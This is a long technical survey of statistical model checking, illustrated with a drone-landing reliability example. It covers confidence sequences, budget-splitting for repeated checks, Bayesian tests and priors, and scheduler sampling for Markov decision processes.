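| 1 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.70 | 1.27 |
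| 100 | 1.91 | 4.45 | No budget left |

Equal shares are best at the tenth check if the engineers are sure they will never want an eleventh. Halving the share at each check is risky. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the intervals never narrow to a point if the checks are evenly spaced and the shares shrink by a constant factor. With halving and a check every 100 landings, the Hoeffding half-width stays above 0.058 however many landings the engineers run. Halving works only if the gaps between checks also grow. Growing gaps help with 1/i² shares too, because fewer checks use up less of the budget, but the test may then run well past the point where it could have stopped.

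The same remedy works for averages. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde and colleagues note that recomputing the DKW bounds until they are narrow enough is unsound, and they restore the guarantee by splitting δ over the checks.

### Stopping at a relative error

Stopping rules are especially useful for relative error, because the required number of runs depends on the unknown probability. Parmentier and Legay describe two such rules in *Adaptive Stopping Algorithms Based on Concentration Inequalities*. Both divide the allowed failure probability δ among all the runs, giving run t a share of δ/(t(t + 1)). Let cₜ be the half-width of the confidence interval that this share allows after t runs. The basic rule stops when the estimate is at least cₜ(1 + 1/ε). If the true value is within cₜ of the estimate, it is then at least cₜ/ε, so the relative error is at most ε.

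AdaSelect computes cₜ from Hoeffding's inequality. EBStop uses Bernstein's inequality, which gives a narrower interval when the outcomes vary little, as they do when failures are rare. Parmentier and Legay tested both on an event with a probability of 0.001, with ε and δ also set to 0.001. AdaSelect took about 20 million runs and EBStop took 230,000, while the Okamoto bound for an absolute error of 0.001 gave 3.8 million. A stopping rule based on a loose inequality can therefore need more runs than fixing the sample size in advance. Both rules can save computing time by checking the stopping condition only when the sample has grown by some factor, though this adds a few runs.

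Watanabe's simpler rule stops once the event has occurred more than 3(1 + ε) ln(2/δ)/ε² times. For a 10% relative error at 99% confidence, that means stopping after 1,749 failed landings, however many landings that takes. Jegourel and colleagues compared three methods at these settings for an event with a probability of 0.01. On average, an older algorithm by Dagum and colleagues took about 804,000 runs, Watanabe's rule took 175,000 and the method by Jegourel and colleagues took 122,000. However, the 122,000 figure has no strict guarantee, because for small probabilities they replaced the Clopper-Pearson interval in their method with the Agresti-Coull interval. If the engineers knew q in advance, about 66,000 runs would be enough.

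### Confidence sequences

Splitting the budget treats each check as a separate experiment, even though the intervals after 1,000 and 1,001 landings use almost the same data. A confidence sequence takes advantage of this overlap. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of them contain p. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to coverage of at least 1 − δ under every stopping rule, so the engineers can stop when the interval is narrow, when it lies entirely above 0.99 or when the computing budget runs out.

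One way to build such a sequence is to bet against every candidate value of p.

1. Pick a candidate r and start its score at 1.
2. Before each run, use the earlier runs to predict the probability of success. Call the prediction g.
3. After a success, multiply the score by g/r. After a failure, multiply it by (1 − g)/(1 − r).
4. Discard r for good once its score exceeds 1/δ, which is 20 for 95% confidence.

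The score is the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at the odds that r implies. If r is the true p, the gambler has no advantage, because the average factor is r · g/r + (1 − r) · (1 − g)/(1 − r) = 1. The score is then a test martingale, which means that it starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected next value equal to its current value. If r is wrong and the predictions are good, the score tends to grow.

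The probability that a test martingale ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ (Ville's inequality). For δ = 0.05, the martingale is like the money of a gambler who has no advantage, starts with 1 and quits on reaching 20. The average amount held by such gamblers cannot exceed 1, but if more than 5% of them reached 20, their money alone would push the average above 1. The procedure therefore discards the true p with probability at most 5%, however many runs it uses. The values it has not discarded form the confidence sequence.

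The prediction g can be almost anything that uses only earlier runs. The plain success rate is a bad choice, because after a first success it predicts certain success, and the first failure then reduces every candidate's score to zero for good. One of the versions that Kueffner and colleagues test starts from a uniform Beta distribution, which gives g = (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n runs. Multiplying out the factors gives a simple formula for the score:

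score of r = 1 / ( (n + 1) · P(s successes in n runs if p = r) )

At 95% confidence, the interval after n runs therefore contains every r under which the observed count has probability at least 0.05/(n + 1). A program can find the interval's two ends by repeatedly halving a search range.

| Successes | Clopper-Pearson, one planned look | Confidence sequence, any stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| 995 of 1,000 | 0.988 to 0.998 | 0.980 to 0.9996 |
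| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.9963 to 1 | 0.9901 to 1 |
| 9,950 of 10,000 | 0.993 to 0.996 | 0.991 to 0.997 |

The intervals in the confidence sequence are two to three times as wide in these cases. If the drone never fails, the lower bound on its success probability passes 0.99 after 984 landings, compared with 368 for a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval at a planned sample size. In return, the engineers don't have to choose a sample size in advance, and if the drone fails once, they can keep testing without losing the guarantee.

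Like Wald's test, the method multiplies likelihood ratios. It compares each candidate value with a prediction that improves as the data come in, whereas Wald's test compares two values fixed in advance, so it needs no indifference region. Other confidence sequences use Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality. Some, called stitched sequences, divide the allowed error probability among checks that get steadily further apart and use Ville's inequality to cover the runs in between.

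### A flaw in earlier proofs for MDPs

Researchers have mistakenly reused δ in work on MDPs whose transition probabilities a program has to learn from samples. The usual procedure samples some runs, computes an interval for each transition probability, and solves the resulting model for bounds on the best achievable p. If the bounds are too far apart, it samples more runs and repeats the calculation. Kueffner and colleagues identify six earlier papers that use all of δ in every round. The correctness proofs in these papers assume that because each round is sound, the last one is too.

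Their counterexample uses the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the largest swings of an average. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the success rate after n tosses differs from 0.5 by about √(ln ln n/(2n)) infinitely often. The half-width of an ordinary interval shrinks like 1/√n. Since ln ln n grows without limit, these swings eventually exceed the half-width, so an endless series of ordinary intervals is certain to miss p at some point.

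Kueffner and colleagues then build a system in which the procedure stops exactly when this happens. Reaching the goal takes two steps. The first succeeds with probability p and the second always succeeds, but the program has sampled the second step so little that its interval is still 0 to 1. The interval for the whole task therefore runs from 0 to U, where U is the upper limit for the first step. The procedure stops when this interval is narrower than the required width. If that width equals p, the procedure stops only when U is below p, which the law guarantees will happen, so the final interval always excludes the true probability, p.

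This disproves the general argument, but we can infer little from it about results in practice. The example needs a lopsided way of sampling, an unlucky choice of width and possibly an enormous number of runs. For a fair coin and 95% Hoeffding intervals, the swings that the law describes exceed the half-width only at about e⁴⁰ tosses, or 2 × 10¹⁷. Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which the existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably, because these intervals are so wide. Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrower, and their coverage can drop below the stated level within a few hundred runs, as in the drone example with p = 0.979.

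A 2019 method had already avoided the flaw in theory by halving the share of δ in each round, but its code did not distribute δ properly. Kueffner and colleagues corrected the code and used the method as their baseline. Their own design divides δ once, among all state-action pairs, and runs a separate confidence sequence for each pair. Every new sample improves the bounds immediately, and the program uses them to decide which actions to try next. The most efficient version, the value test, bets against whole distributions over the next state and derives limits on the average value of that state directly, without estimating the individual transition probabilities.

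The comparison covered 20 methods on standard MDP models, with each experiment repeated ten times. A method's score is the number of samples it needed relative to the best method on each model, averaged over the models.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test, new design | 1.3 |
| Clopper-Pearson with halved shares, new design | 1.6 |
| Clopper-Pearson with 1/i² shares, old procedure | 5.9 |
| Hoeffding with halved shares, old procedure | 22 |
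| Corrected 2019 method | 50 |

The paper's headline result, an average 50-fold saving in samples, compares the baseline with whichever method was best on each model. The value test alone gives a saving of about 38-fold. Much of the saving does not depend on confidence sequences. The old procedure with Clopper-Pearson intervals and 1/i² shares needs about an eighth as many samples as the baseline, and the new design does nearly as well with split-budget Clopper-Pearson intervals as with the value test. The baseline also takes more samples than necessary on easy models because it waits for at least 100,000 runs between checks, while the other versions of the old procedure start with gaps of a few hundred.

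## Bayesian estimates and Bayes factors

The methods so far treat p as a fixed unknown number, so none of them gives the probability that a drone meets the requirement. Bayesian methods do, because they describe uncertainty about p with a probability distribution. The engineers choose a distribution, called the prior, before the first landing, then update it with the landing results to get the posterior. Zuliani and colleagues use this idea in two procedures, one that computes an interval for p and one that tests whether p reaches the threshold θ.

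### Updating by counting

The prior on the success probability p is a Beta distribution. The density of Beta(a, b) at p is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1), and a sequence with s successes and f failures has probability p^s (1 − p)^f. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density is proportional to their product, p^(a+s−1) (1 − p)^(b+f−1). The posterior is therefore Beta(a + s, b + f), so the program only has to add the new counts to a and b.

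Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 995 successes and five failures, it becomes Beta(996, 6), whose mean is 996/1,002, or about 0.994. A weighted mixture of Beta distributions can approximate a more complicated prior.

### Reporting an interval

For the interval, the user chooses a prior, a half-width ε and a probability c.

1. Simulate a run, check it and update the counts.
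2. Take the interval that extends ε on either side of the posterior mean. If it sticks out below 0 or above 1, slide it back inside without changing its width.
3. Compute the posterior probability that p lies in the interval.
4. Stop if this probability exceeds c. Otherwise return to step 1.

With a uniform prior, ε = 0.01 and c = 0.95, the procedure stops after 148 landings if the drone never fails, and it returns the interval from 0.98 to 1. Given the prior and the landings, the probability that p lies in this interval is just over 0.95.

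### Testing the threshold

The test works with odds. If a claim has probability 0.8, its odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The Bayes factor B is the number by which the data multiply the prior odds:

posterior odds = B × prior odds

If π is the prior probability that p is at least θ, and F is the posterior probability that it is below θ, then

B = ((1 − π)/π) × ((1 − F)/F)

The user sets a limit T above 1. After every run, the program computes B. It accepts the claim that p is at least θ if B exceeds T, rejects it if B is below 1/T, and otherwise simulates another run. Unlike Wald's test, the Bayes factor test needs no indifference region. *SReach* (2014) describes a tool for checking stochastic systems that offers the test with and without one.

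For the drone, the uniform prior gives π = 0.01, since the values from 0.99 to 1 cover a hundredth of the range. After n landings without a failure, F is 0.99^(n+1), so

B = 99 × (1/0.99^(n+1) − 1)

The table shows how many landings the drone needs in total.

| Failures | Bayes factor above 100 | Posterior probability of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 298 |
| 1 | 168 | 472 |
| 2 | 268 | 627 |

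After 69 clean landings, B is about 101. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out a scale by the statistician Harold Jeffreys on which anything above 30 is very strong evidence. But the prior odds that the drone meets the requirement were only 1 to 99. Multiplying them by B gives posterior odds of about 101 to 99, or a probability of about 0.505.

A posterior probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, which requires a Bayes factor of 19 × 99 = 1,881. The drone reaches this after 298 landings without a failure. The fixed plan in an earlier section needed 299 to give a drone with p = 0.99 only a 5% chance of passing. The Bayesian calculation instead gives a 5% probability that this particular drone misses the requirement, assuming the uniform prior.

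Suppose instead that the prior gives even odds that p is above 0.99, with the weight spread evenly on each side. The Bayes factor after 69 landings is still 101, but the posterior probability that p is above 0.99 is now 0.99. That probability reaches 0.95 after only 17 successful landings in a row, which a drone with a p of 0.98 would achieve 71% of the time.

### The fuel-control study

Zuliani and colleagues tried both procedures on a fuel controller for a petrol engine, a demonstration model that comes with the simulation software Simulink. The controller keeps the air-to-fuel ratio near 14.6. It supplies extra fuel if one sensor fails and shuts the engine down if two or more fail at once. The researchers added random one-second faults to three sensors. A run passed if the fuel flow never stayed at zero for a full second within 100 seconds.

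The experiments varied the average time between faults. The tests used T = 1,000 and even prior odds, with a uniform distribution on each side of the threshold. The estimates used a uniform prior, ε = 0.01 and c = 0.99.

| Average seconds between faults, by sensor | Estimate of p | Runs for the estimate | Is p at least 0.9? | Is p at least 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.356 | 15,205 | No, 8 runs | No, 2 runs |
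| 10, 8, 9 | 0.853 | 8,331 | No, 710 runs | No, 8 runs |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.984 | 1,121 | Yes, 44 runs | No, 1,626 runs |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.996 | 227 | Yes, 44 runs | Yes, 239 runs |

The tests are fast when p is far from the threshold, and the estimates are fast when p is close to 1. The longest test took 3,995 seconds, nearly all of it spent on simulation, with about one second for the Bayes factor calculations.

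Zuliani and colleagues calculated that the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound requires 23,026 runs for the same half-width and 99% confidence, about 100 times the 227 runs in the last row. The 2010 conference version of the paper claims a reduction in runs of two to three orders of magnitude because it uses the looser formula of Hérault and colleagues, which gives 211,933 runs.

Both comparisons overstate the advantage of the Bayesian method. When p was 0.5, the Bayesian procedure averaged 16,582 runs, almost as many as the roughly 16,700 that a fixed sample with the Clopper-Pearson interval needs in the worst case. When p is close to 1, most of the saving comes from stopping early, which non-Bayesian methods can also do. With no failures, the confidence sequence from the previous section would reach the same width at 99% confidence after 540 runs, which is more than 227 but far fewer than 23,026.

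*Statistical Model Checking for Safety Critical Hybrid Systems* (Kim, Kim and Kim) compared the Bayesian test with two others on the same controller, using the fault times in the first row. The table gives the average number of runs over five repetitions, with error limits of 0.001 or T = 1,000. The two non-Bayesian tests used an indifference region extending 0.03 on either side of the threshold.

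| Threshold | Single sampling plan | SPRT | Bayes factor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1,764 | 128 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 807 | 787 | 4,013 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 12, wrong answer | 35 |

The SPRT gives the wrong answer at a threshold of 0.99 because the upper end of its indifference region is 0.99 + 0.03, which is above 1 and so impossible for a probability. At a threshold of 0.9, the Bayesian test is the slowest because p was about 0.886, close to the threshold. This value is inside the other tests' indifference region, where either answer is acceptable, but the Bayesian test has to continue sampling until the evidence is strong.

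Kim and colleagues' estimate of 0.886 also conflicts with the 0.356 that Zuliani and colleagues found for the same property and nominal fault times. The two simulations must have differed in some other way. No statistical method would have detected the difference, because each estimate can be right for its own simulator.

### The case for a prior and the case against

The main argument for a posterior is that it gives the probability that the drone meets the requirement, which is what the buyer wants to know. People often misread a confidence level as this probability. A prior also lets engineers use what they already know. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions the past operation of similar software as one source of this knowledge.

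The main argument against the Bayesian approach is that its results depend on the prior, which two reasonable people can choose differently. Zuliani and colleagues accept that the choice is subjective but think it matters little in practice. They argue that simulated runs are easy to generate, so the data eventually outweigh even a fairly bad prior, and that a uniform prior is usually good enough. The exception is a prior that gives some values of p zero probability, because those values keep zero probability however much data is collected.

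This is convincing when p is 0.5 and there are 10,000 runs, but less so for the drone, because the buyer wants to decide after a few hundred landings and the prior determines how many are needed.

| Prior | Prior probability that p is at least 0.99 | Clean landings for a posterior of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01 | 298 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.064 | 191 |
| Even odds, uniform on each side of 0.99 | 0.5 | 17 |

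The uniform prior is not neutral here, because it treats the drone as equally likely to crash on more than half its landings and on fewer than half, which nobody who had trained the network would believe. Jeffreys' prior is a common default for yes-or-no data, but few people believe it either. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) report in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that this prior makes values of p within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as likely as values between 0.49 and 0.51. They asked several statisticians who use the prior whether they would accept a bet that was favourable under it, and most said no.

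Posterior intervals also need not have frequentist coverage. Zuliani and colleagues point out that coverage is usually good with weak priors, and that the Bayesian and normal-approximation intervals agree for large samples. But stopping early can lower the coverage for particular values of p. If the drone's true p is 0.979, the interval procedure above ends with an interval entirely above 0.979 more than 8% of the time, although c is 0.95. For instance, this happens if the first 148 landings all succeed, which has probability 4.3%.

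### Does Bayesian stopping need a correction?

Some Bayesians hold that engineers may check the results after every run and stop when they like, without correcting for this. In *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) distinguish three meanings of this claim.

The stopping rule does not change the posterior, provided that the prior does not depend on that rule. If 298 landings all succeed, a uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(299, 1), whether the engineers planned 298 landings or checked after each one. Jeffreys' prior does depend on the stopping rule, so an engineer who uses it and then changes the rule no longer knows which prior applies.

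The posterior probability can also be interpreted in terms of calibration. If a factory's drones have values of p drawn at random from the prior, then 95% of the drones whose tests end with a posterior probability of 0.95 will meet the requirement, whatever the stopping rule. This may not hold for a real factory, where the values of p need not follow the prior. If every drone from a real factory had a p of 0.98, every drone that passed the test would fall short of the requirement.

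De Heide and Grünwald tested this with simulated experiments on a fertiliser. They stopped each experiment when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The reported odds were correct when they drew the size of the fertiliser's effect from the prior, but clearly too high on average when they fixed it at one plausible value. The error was much smaller with a fixed number of observations.

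The last meaning concerns the probability of a wrong decision. Zuliani and colleagues prove that this probability is at most 1/T for any prior, and *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL** (2022) states a similar bound. Hendriksen and colleagues show that if a hypothesis consists of a single value of p, such a bound holds for that value under any stopping rule. If the hypothesis contains many values, such as everything below 0.99, the bound holds only for the average over the prior.

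The difference is large for the drone. With T = 100, the test accepts any drone that succeeds in its first 69 landings. A drone with a p of 0.98 does that 25% of the time, and one with a p of 0.989 does so 47% of the time, although both miss the requirement. The 1% bound applies only to the average over drones that miss the requirement, which stays low because the uniform prior includes so many much worse drones that almost never pass.

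Kim and colleagues' results show the same problem. Their controller does not meet the threshold of 0.9, but the Bayes factor test wrongly accepted the hypothesis that it does in one of five repetitions with T = 1,000 and in four of five with T = 10. Five repetitions are few, but even one error would be very unlikely if the error probability were at most 0.001.

Hendriksen and colleagues therefore advise caution with Bayes factors when real decisions about money or health depend on the result, and approving a drone is such a decision. As the single-value case suggests, the engineers can instead compare p = 0.99 exactly with a uniform distribution from 0.99 to 1, and accept the drone when the Bayes factor reaches 20. A drone with p = 0.99 then passes at most 5% of the time, however often the engineers check, and a worse drone is even less likely to pass. This test requires 449 clean landings,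 about 150 more than a posterior of 0.95 requires under the uniform prior.

### Using evidence from an earlier network

Zuliani and colleagues repeated their fuel-control tests with priors concentrated near the true p. The number of runs fell from 710 to 255 in one test, from 1,626 to 1,463 in another, and from 239 to 201 in a third. They got these priors by running their estimation procedure on the same model. This is legitimate because p had not changed, but these counts exclude the runs that produced the priors.

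Retraining changes p, so the old network's landings are evidence about the new network only if the engineers have a reason to think the two are alike. Suppose the old network made 1,000 landings without a failure. The table shows how many failure-free landings the new network needs for a posterior probability of 0.95, depending on how the engineers use the old network's record.

| Use of the old record | New clean landings needed |
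|---|---|
| Ignore it and use a uniform prior | 298 |
| Count each old landing as a tenth of a new one | 198 |
| 10% chance that the old record still applies, otherwise a uniform prior | 78 |
| 50% chance that it still applies, otherwise a uniform prior | 16 |
| Count it in full | 0 |

Counting the old record in full is indefensible because the buyer would have to accept the new network without testing it, and bad results would barely change the posterior. If the new network crashed in five of its first 50 landings, the posterior probability that it met the requirement would still be 0.951. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) describes this problem for engineering systems in general. The more data there are on the old system, the more slowly the estimate moves to the new failure rate. The paper recommends modelling the expected change instead.

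The two mixtures in the table are a simple way to do that. If the prior gives a 50% chance that the old record still applies, the same five crashes reduce the posterior probability to about 0.00002, because they quickly make it unlikely that the record applies. The weak point is the 50%. The engineers could defend it if they had retrained the network many times before, tested each version thoroughly in the same simulator and found that about half the versions were as reliable as their predecessors. Without such a history, they would be using a guess in place of 282 landings.

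In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineers state only the beliefs they can justify instead of a full prior, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior that fits those beliefs. If their only belief is an even chance that p is at least 0.99, that prior puts half its weight at exactly 0.99 and the other half just below, and no number of clean landings can raise the posterior probability that p is at least 0.99 above 0.5. With an even chance that the network never fails, 293 clean landings are enough to raise that probability to 0.95, but such a belief is hard to justify for a drone in random wind.

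*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites an extension of this method that assumes a software change is an improvement and uses safe operation before the change as evidence about the changed software. Retraining does not guarantee improvement, since a network retrained to handle stronger gusts may land less reliably in light wind.

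The engineers should settle on a prior before the new network's first landing and then check it against the results, as *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) recommends. Under the prior that counts all 1,000 old landings, the probability of five or more crashes in 50 landings is about one in five million. After a result that unlikely, the engineers should discard the prior, even though the posterior still favours the drone.

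## Models that leave choices open

The drone has a single p only because the engineers assigned the wind a probability distribution. If they know which gusts can occur at a landing site but not how likely each one is, the model is an MDP. The network still sets the thrust, but a scheduler chooses the gust at every time step. Since p depends on the scheduler, the model has a range of values from the lowest possible p to the highest.

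Whether the lowest or highest p matters depends on who makes the choice. Nobody controls the wind, so a buyer who wants safe landings in any permitted wind needs the lowest p to be at least 0.99. If the thrust were the open choice, the highest p would be the probability of a safe landing with the best possible controller. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a virus in a computer network. If the virus spreads at random, each computer has a single probability of infection, but if the virus can choose its next target, that probability may be very low or close to 1, depending on its choices.

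### Choosing at random

D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that many tools implicitly make open choices uniformly at random. This gives a single value of p, but that value may not be useful.

Suppose a gust comes from the left or the right in each of the last ten seconds of the descent, and the drone misses the pad only if all ten come from the same side. If the tool picks a side at random each time, the drone misses once in 512 landings on average. The estimate of p is then about 0.998, and the drone passes. In a steady crosswind, however, it misses every time. The true value of p can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the wind, and the estimate of 0.998 applies only when each gust is equally likely to come from either side, independently of the others.

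Choosing at random is harmless when the choices don't affect p. For example, if two drones land on pads far apart, the order in which the simulator updates them does not change p. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) mentions earlier methods that detect such cases during the simulation and then apply ordinary statistical model checking. These methods don't help with the wind, where the choices do affect p.

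### A scheduler in a single number

To estimate p under one scheduler, the program has to make the same choices in every run. It could store them in a table with one action for each state, but for a drone with 10¹² gridded states the table would be far too large. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez replaced the table with an integer, the seed. In its current form, the method works like this:

1. Pick a seed at random.
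2. When a run reaches a state with k possible actions, join the seed and the state into one string of bits and compute its hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string.
3. Divide the hash by k and use the remainder to select the action.
4. Draw the next state at random as usual, with fresh random numbers in every run.

As a toy example, let the hash be the remainder when 16 × seed + state is divided by 13. An even hash means wind from the left, and an odd hash means wind from the right. With seed 5, states 3 and 4 have hashes 5 and 6, so the wind blows from the right in state 3 and from the left in state 4. With seed 6, the hashes are 8 and 9, so both directions switch.

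A scheduler has to be able to respond to the state the drone has reached. Fixing the sequence of random numbers that makes the choices would be simpler, but Legay and colleagues point out that the tenth choice would then be the same in every run, whatever the state.

Some properties also require it to respond to the past. Suppose a patrol drone has to leave its base at the first step, return at the second and then stay for four more. At the base, one action makes it leave with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.1. Using the first action once and the second from then on succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33. A scheduler that always uses the same action at the base achieves at most 0.07. To cover such cases, the program hashes the whole sequence of states so far. It doesn't have to store the sequence, because it can update the hash h after each state:

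new h = (2ᵇ × h + state) mod m

Here b is the number of bits in a state and m is a large prime. The toy hash is the first step of this formula, with b = 4 and m = 13.

### Reporting the best of many schedulers

The simplest search tries M seeds, runs the same number of simulations for each and reports the highest or lowest estimate. Without a correction, this estimate is biased. Suppose engineers try 300 schedulers for the thrust, all with a true p of 0.985, and simulate 1,000 landings with each. Each scheduler has 15 failures on average, but the one with the fewest has five or fewer with probability 0.55. With five failures, its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.988 to 0.998, which excludes the true value. The same bias occurs when engineers train 300 networks and report the test result of the best one. Legay and colleagues note that as the number of schedulers grows, the highest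 estimate tends to 1 and the lowest to 0, whatever the true values are.

Their correction makes all M estimates accurate at once. The runs for different schedulers are independent, so if each estimate may be wrong with probability δ_M, all of them are right with probability (1 − δ_M)^M. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives

δ_M = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M)

which is close to δ/M. Putting δ_M into the Okamoto bound gives the number of runs per scheduler. The table shows the result for a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence.

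| Schedulers | Landings for each | Landings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 | 18,445 |
| 300 | 46,800 | 14 million |
| 10,000 | 64,400 | 644 million |
| 1 million | 87,400 | 87 billion |

The correction itself adds little computation, since testing a million schedulers takes less than five times as many landings per scheduler as testing one. The total is large because every scheduler is tested so precisely.

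Wald's test needs the same correction when the engineers ask whether any scheduler reaches the threshold. With 300 schedulers, the error limits drop from 0.05 to 0.00017, and a scheduler with no failures needs 859 landings to be accepted instead of 292. Legay and colleagues criticise an earlier method for repeating its test on new candidates without such a correction, because enough repetitions would eventually produce a wrong result.

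The engineers can also avoid the correction by using one set of runs to choose a scheduler, by any method, and a new set to estimate its p. The new runs played no part in the choice, so the usual 9,701 landings are enough for a Clopper-Pearson interval, however many schedulers the engineers tried.

### Moving the budget to promising seeds

After a few runs, most schedulers are clearly neither the best nor the worst, so testing them all equally is wasteful. Smart sampling, a method from D'Argenio and colleagues, uses a fixed number of runs per round and concentrates them on fewer and fewer schedulers. Suppose the engineers are looking for the worst wind, the one with the highest failure probability, and allow 100,000 landings per round.

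The first round roughly surveys 317 schedulers with 317 landings each. If the highest failure rate is 0.1, a bad scheduler should fail about once in ten landings. The second round therefore tries 10,000 new schedulers with ten landings each and keeps every one that produced a failure. Each later round divides 100,000 new landings among the remaining schedulers and drops the half with fewer failures, until the estimates for those left are precise enough. The whole search takes fewer than 1.7 million landings, compared with 644 million for testing 10,000 schedulers equally.

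The second round can miss a bad wind in two ways. If a share g of all schedulers is bad and these cause failures with probability q on average, the probability of seeing at least one failure from a bad scheduler is roughly

(1 − (1 − g)^M) × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

for M schedulers with N landings each. The first factor is the chance of drawing a bad scheduler at all, and the second is the chance that it shows itself. With q = 0.1 and N = 10, the second factor is only 0.65. That is acceptable if there are 100 bad schedulers among the 10,000, because about 65 of them survive, but a single bad one would be lost about a third of the time.

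D'Argenio and colleagues tried this on standard models with 100,000 runs per round. Every estimate met the half-width and error probability of 0.01 they had set, typically within tens of seconds on 64 processor cores. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) extends the approach from probabilities to averages.

### A bound on one side only

Suppose the search finds a wind for which new landings give a confidence interval for p of 0.935 to 0.945. Then, with the stated confidence, the lowest p over all schedulers is at most 0.945, so the drone does not meet the requirement in every wind. The search can never show that the requirement is met in every wind, because even if the worst wind it finds gives a p of 0.995, an untried seed may produce a worse one.

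How much a failed search means depends on how common bad schedulers are. If 1% of seeds are close to the worst case, 300 random seeds miss them all with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If only one seed in 10,000 is that bad, 300 seeds miss them all 97% of the time. The engineers don't know the share, and in 2026 D'Argenio and colleagues argued that finding out is essentially as hard as the original problem. Leaving aside errors in the individual estimates, 300 seeds do support the claim that at most about 1% of all seeds give a lower p than the worst one tried, but this doesn't limit the chance that a real wind gives a lower p, because a real wind is not a randomly chosen seed.

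For example, a random seed produces the steady crosswind, ten gusts from the same side, with probability 1/512. There is a 56% chance that 300 seeds all miss it, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 1,530 seeds. If the wind had to stay on one side for 60 one-second steps, only about one seed in 6 × 10¹⁷ would produce it, so this ordinary wind would be practically impossible to find.

Giving the hash less information can solve this. Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024), in *Digging for Decision Trees*, let the user mark some of the model's variables as observable and hash only those. If the hash uses only the seed, every scheduler keeps the wind on one side, and the first seed tried makes the drone miss. The bound stays valid because these are still schedulers of the full model. However, the search can no longer find a wind that depends on the unmarked variables, so the engineers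 need some idea of what a bad wind looks like.

The limited number of seeds is a smaller problem. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion schedulers. Many models have more, but the 2026 experiments sampled fewer than 10,000 at a time.

### Several objectives at once

Engineers who can choose the controller may want both a high p and low battery use. There may not be a single scheduler that is best at both, so the answer is a Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where neither objective can improve without worsening the other. The 2026 method approximates this front by sampling.

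Each scheduler's runs give an interval for p and another for the average battery use, which form a box when one is plotted against the other. The program takes the most pessimistic corner of every box and joins the outermost corners. The engineers can reach any point on a joining line by tossing a weighted coin before each flight to choose between the schedulers at its two ends. If every box contains its scheduler's true values, everything on or inside this boundary is achievable. To make it likely that all the boxes do, the program divides the error budget δ among the schedulers and again between the objectives, and it uses new runs for the schedulers that the search keeps. As with a single objective, better trade-offs may exist outside the boundary.

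D'Argenio and colleagues tested three search methods on 40 model instances and compared the methods with exhaustive checkers. The last column of the table gives the factor by which the worst point on the sampled front would have to improve to match the true front, so 1 is perfect. The ranges cover all search methods and settings.

| Model | States | Exhaustive checking | Sampling | Shortfall factor |
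|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine treasure hunt, medium | 532,000 | 3.8 minutes | 2.4 to 22 seconds | 1.35 to 1.71 |
| Submarine treasure hunt, large | 26 million | Over an hour | 2.5 to 28 seconds | 1.71 to 3.08 |
| Fruit tree, two objectives | 2.7 billion | Over an hour | 2.7 to 11 seconds | Not calculated |
| Breakable bottles | 36,000 | 21 seconds | 7.3 to 15 seconds | 10.1 to 32.0 |
| Resource gathering | 3,460 | 0.1 seconds | Over 10 minutes | No result |

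A model's size is a poor predictor of how well sampling works. In the bottle model, a person carries bottles from one place to another and may drop one whenever carrying more than one. A good scheduler has to choose a single bottle for every trip, and a scheduler generated from a random seed almost never does. The exhaustive checker solves this version exactly in 21 seconds, so sampling has no advantage here.

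The most successful search method, which replaced discarded schedulers with new ones, gave the best front on 28 of the 37 instances that had a clear winner. Starting with 3,333 schedulers and 30 runs each usually worked better than starting with 100 schedulers and 1,000 runs each, so trying many schedulers roughly seems more useful than trying a few precisely. The results also varied noticeably with the random choice of seeds, so it is worth repeating a search before trusting its result.

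### From seeds to decision trees

Engineers who find a seed that causes crashes know that a dangerous wind exists, but not how it behaves. Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns solve this by recording the choices. During its final runs with the chosen seed, the program writes every state it visits and the action taken there to a file. It then removes duplicates and passes the list to dtControl, which learns a decision tree from it. The tree covers only states that occurred in those runs. For the drone, the tree might show that the wind always pushes away from the pad, and the engineers could then judge whether such a wind is realistic.

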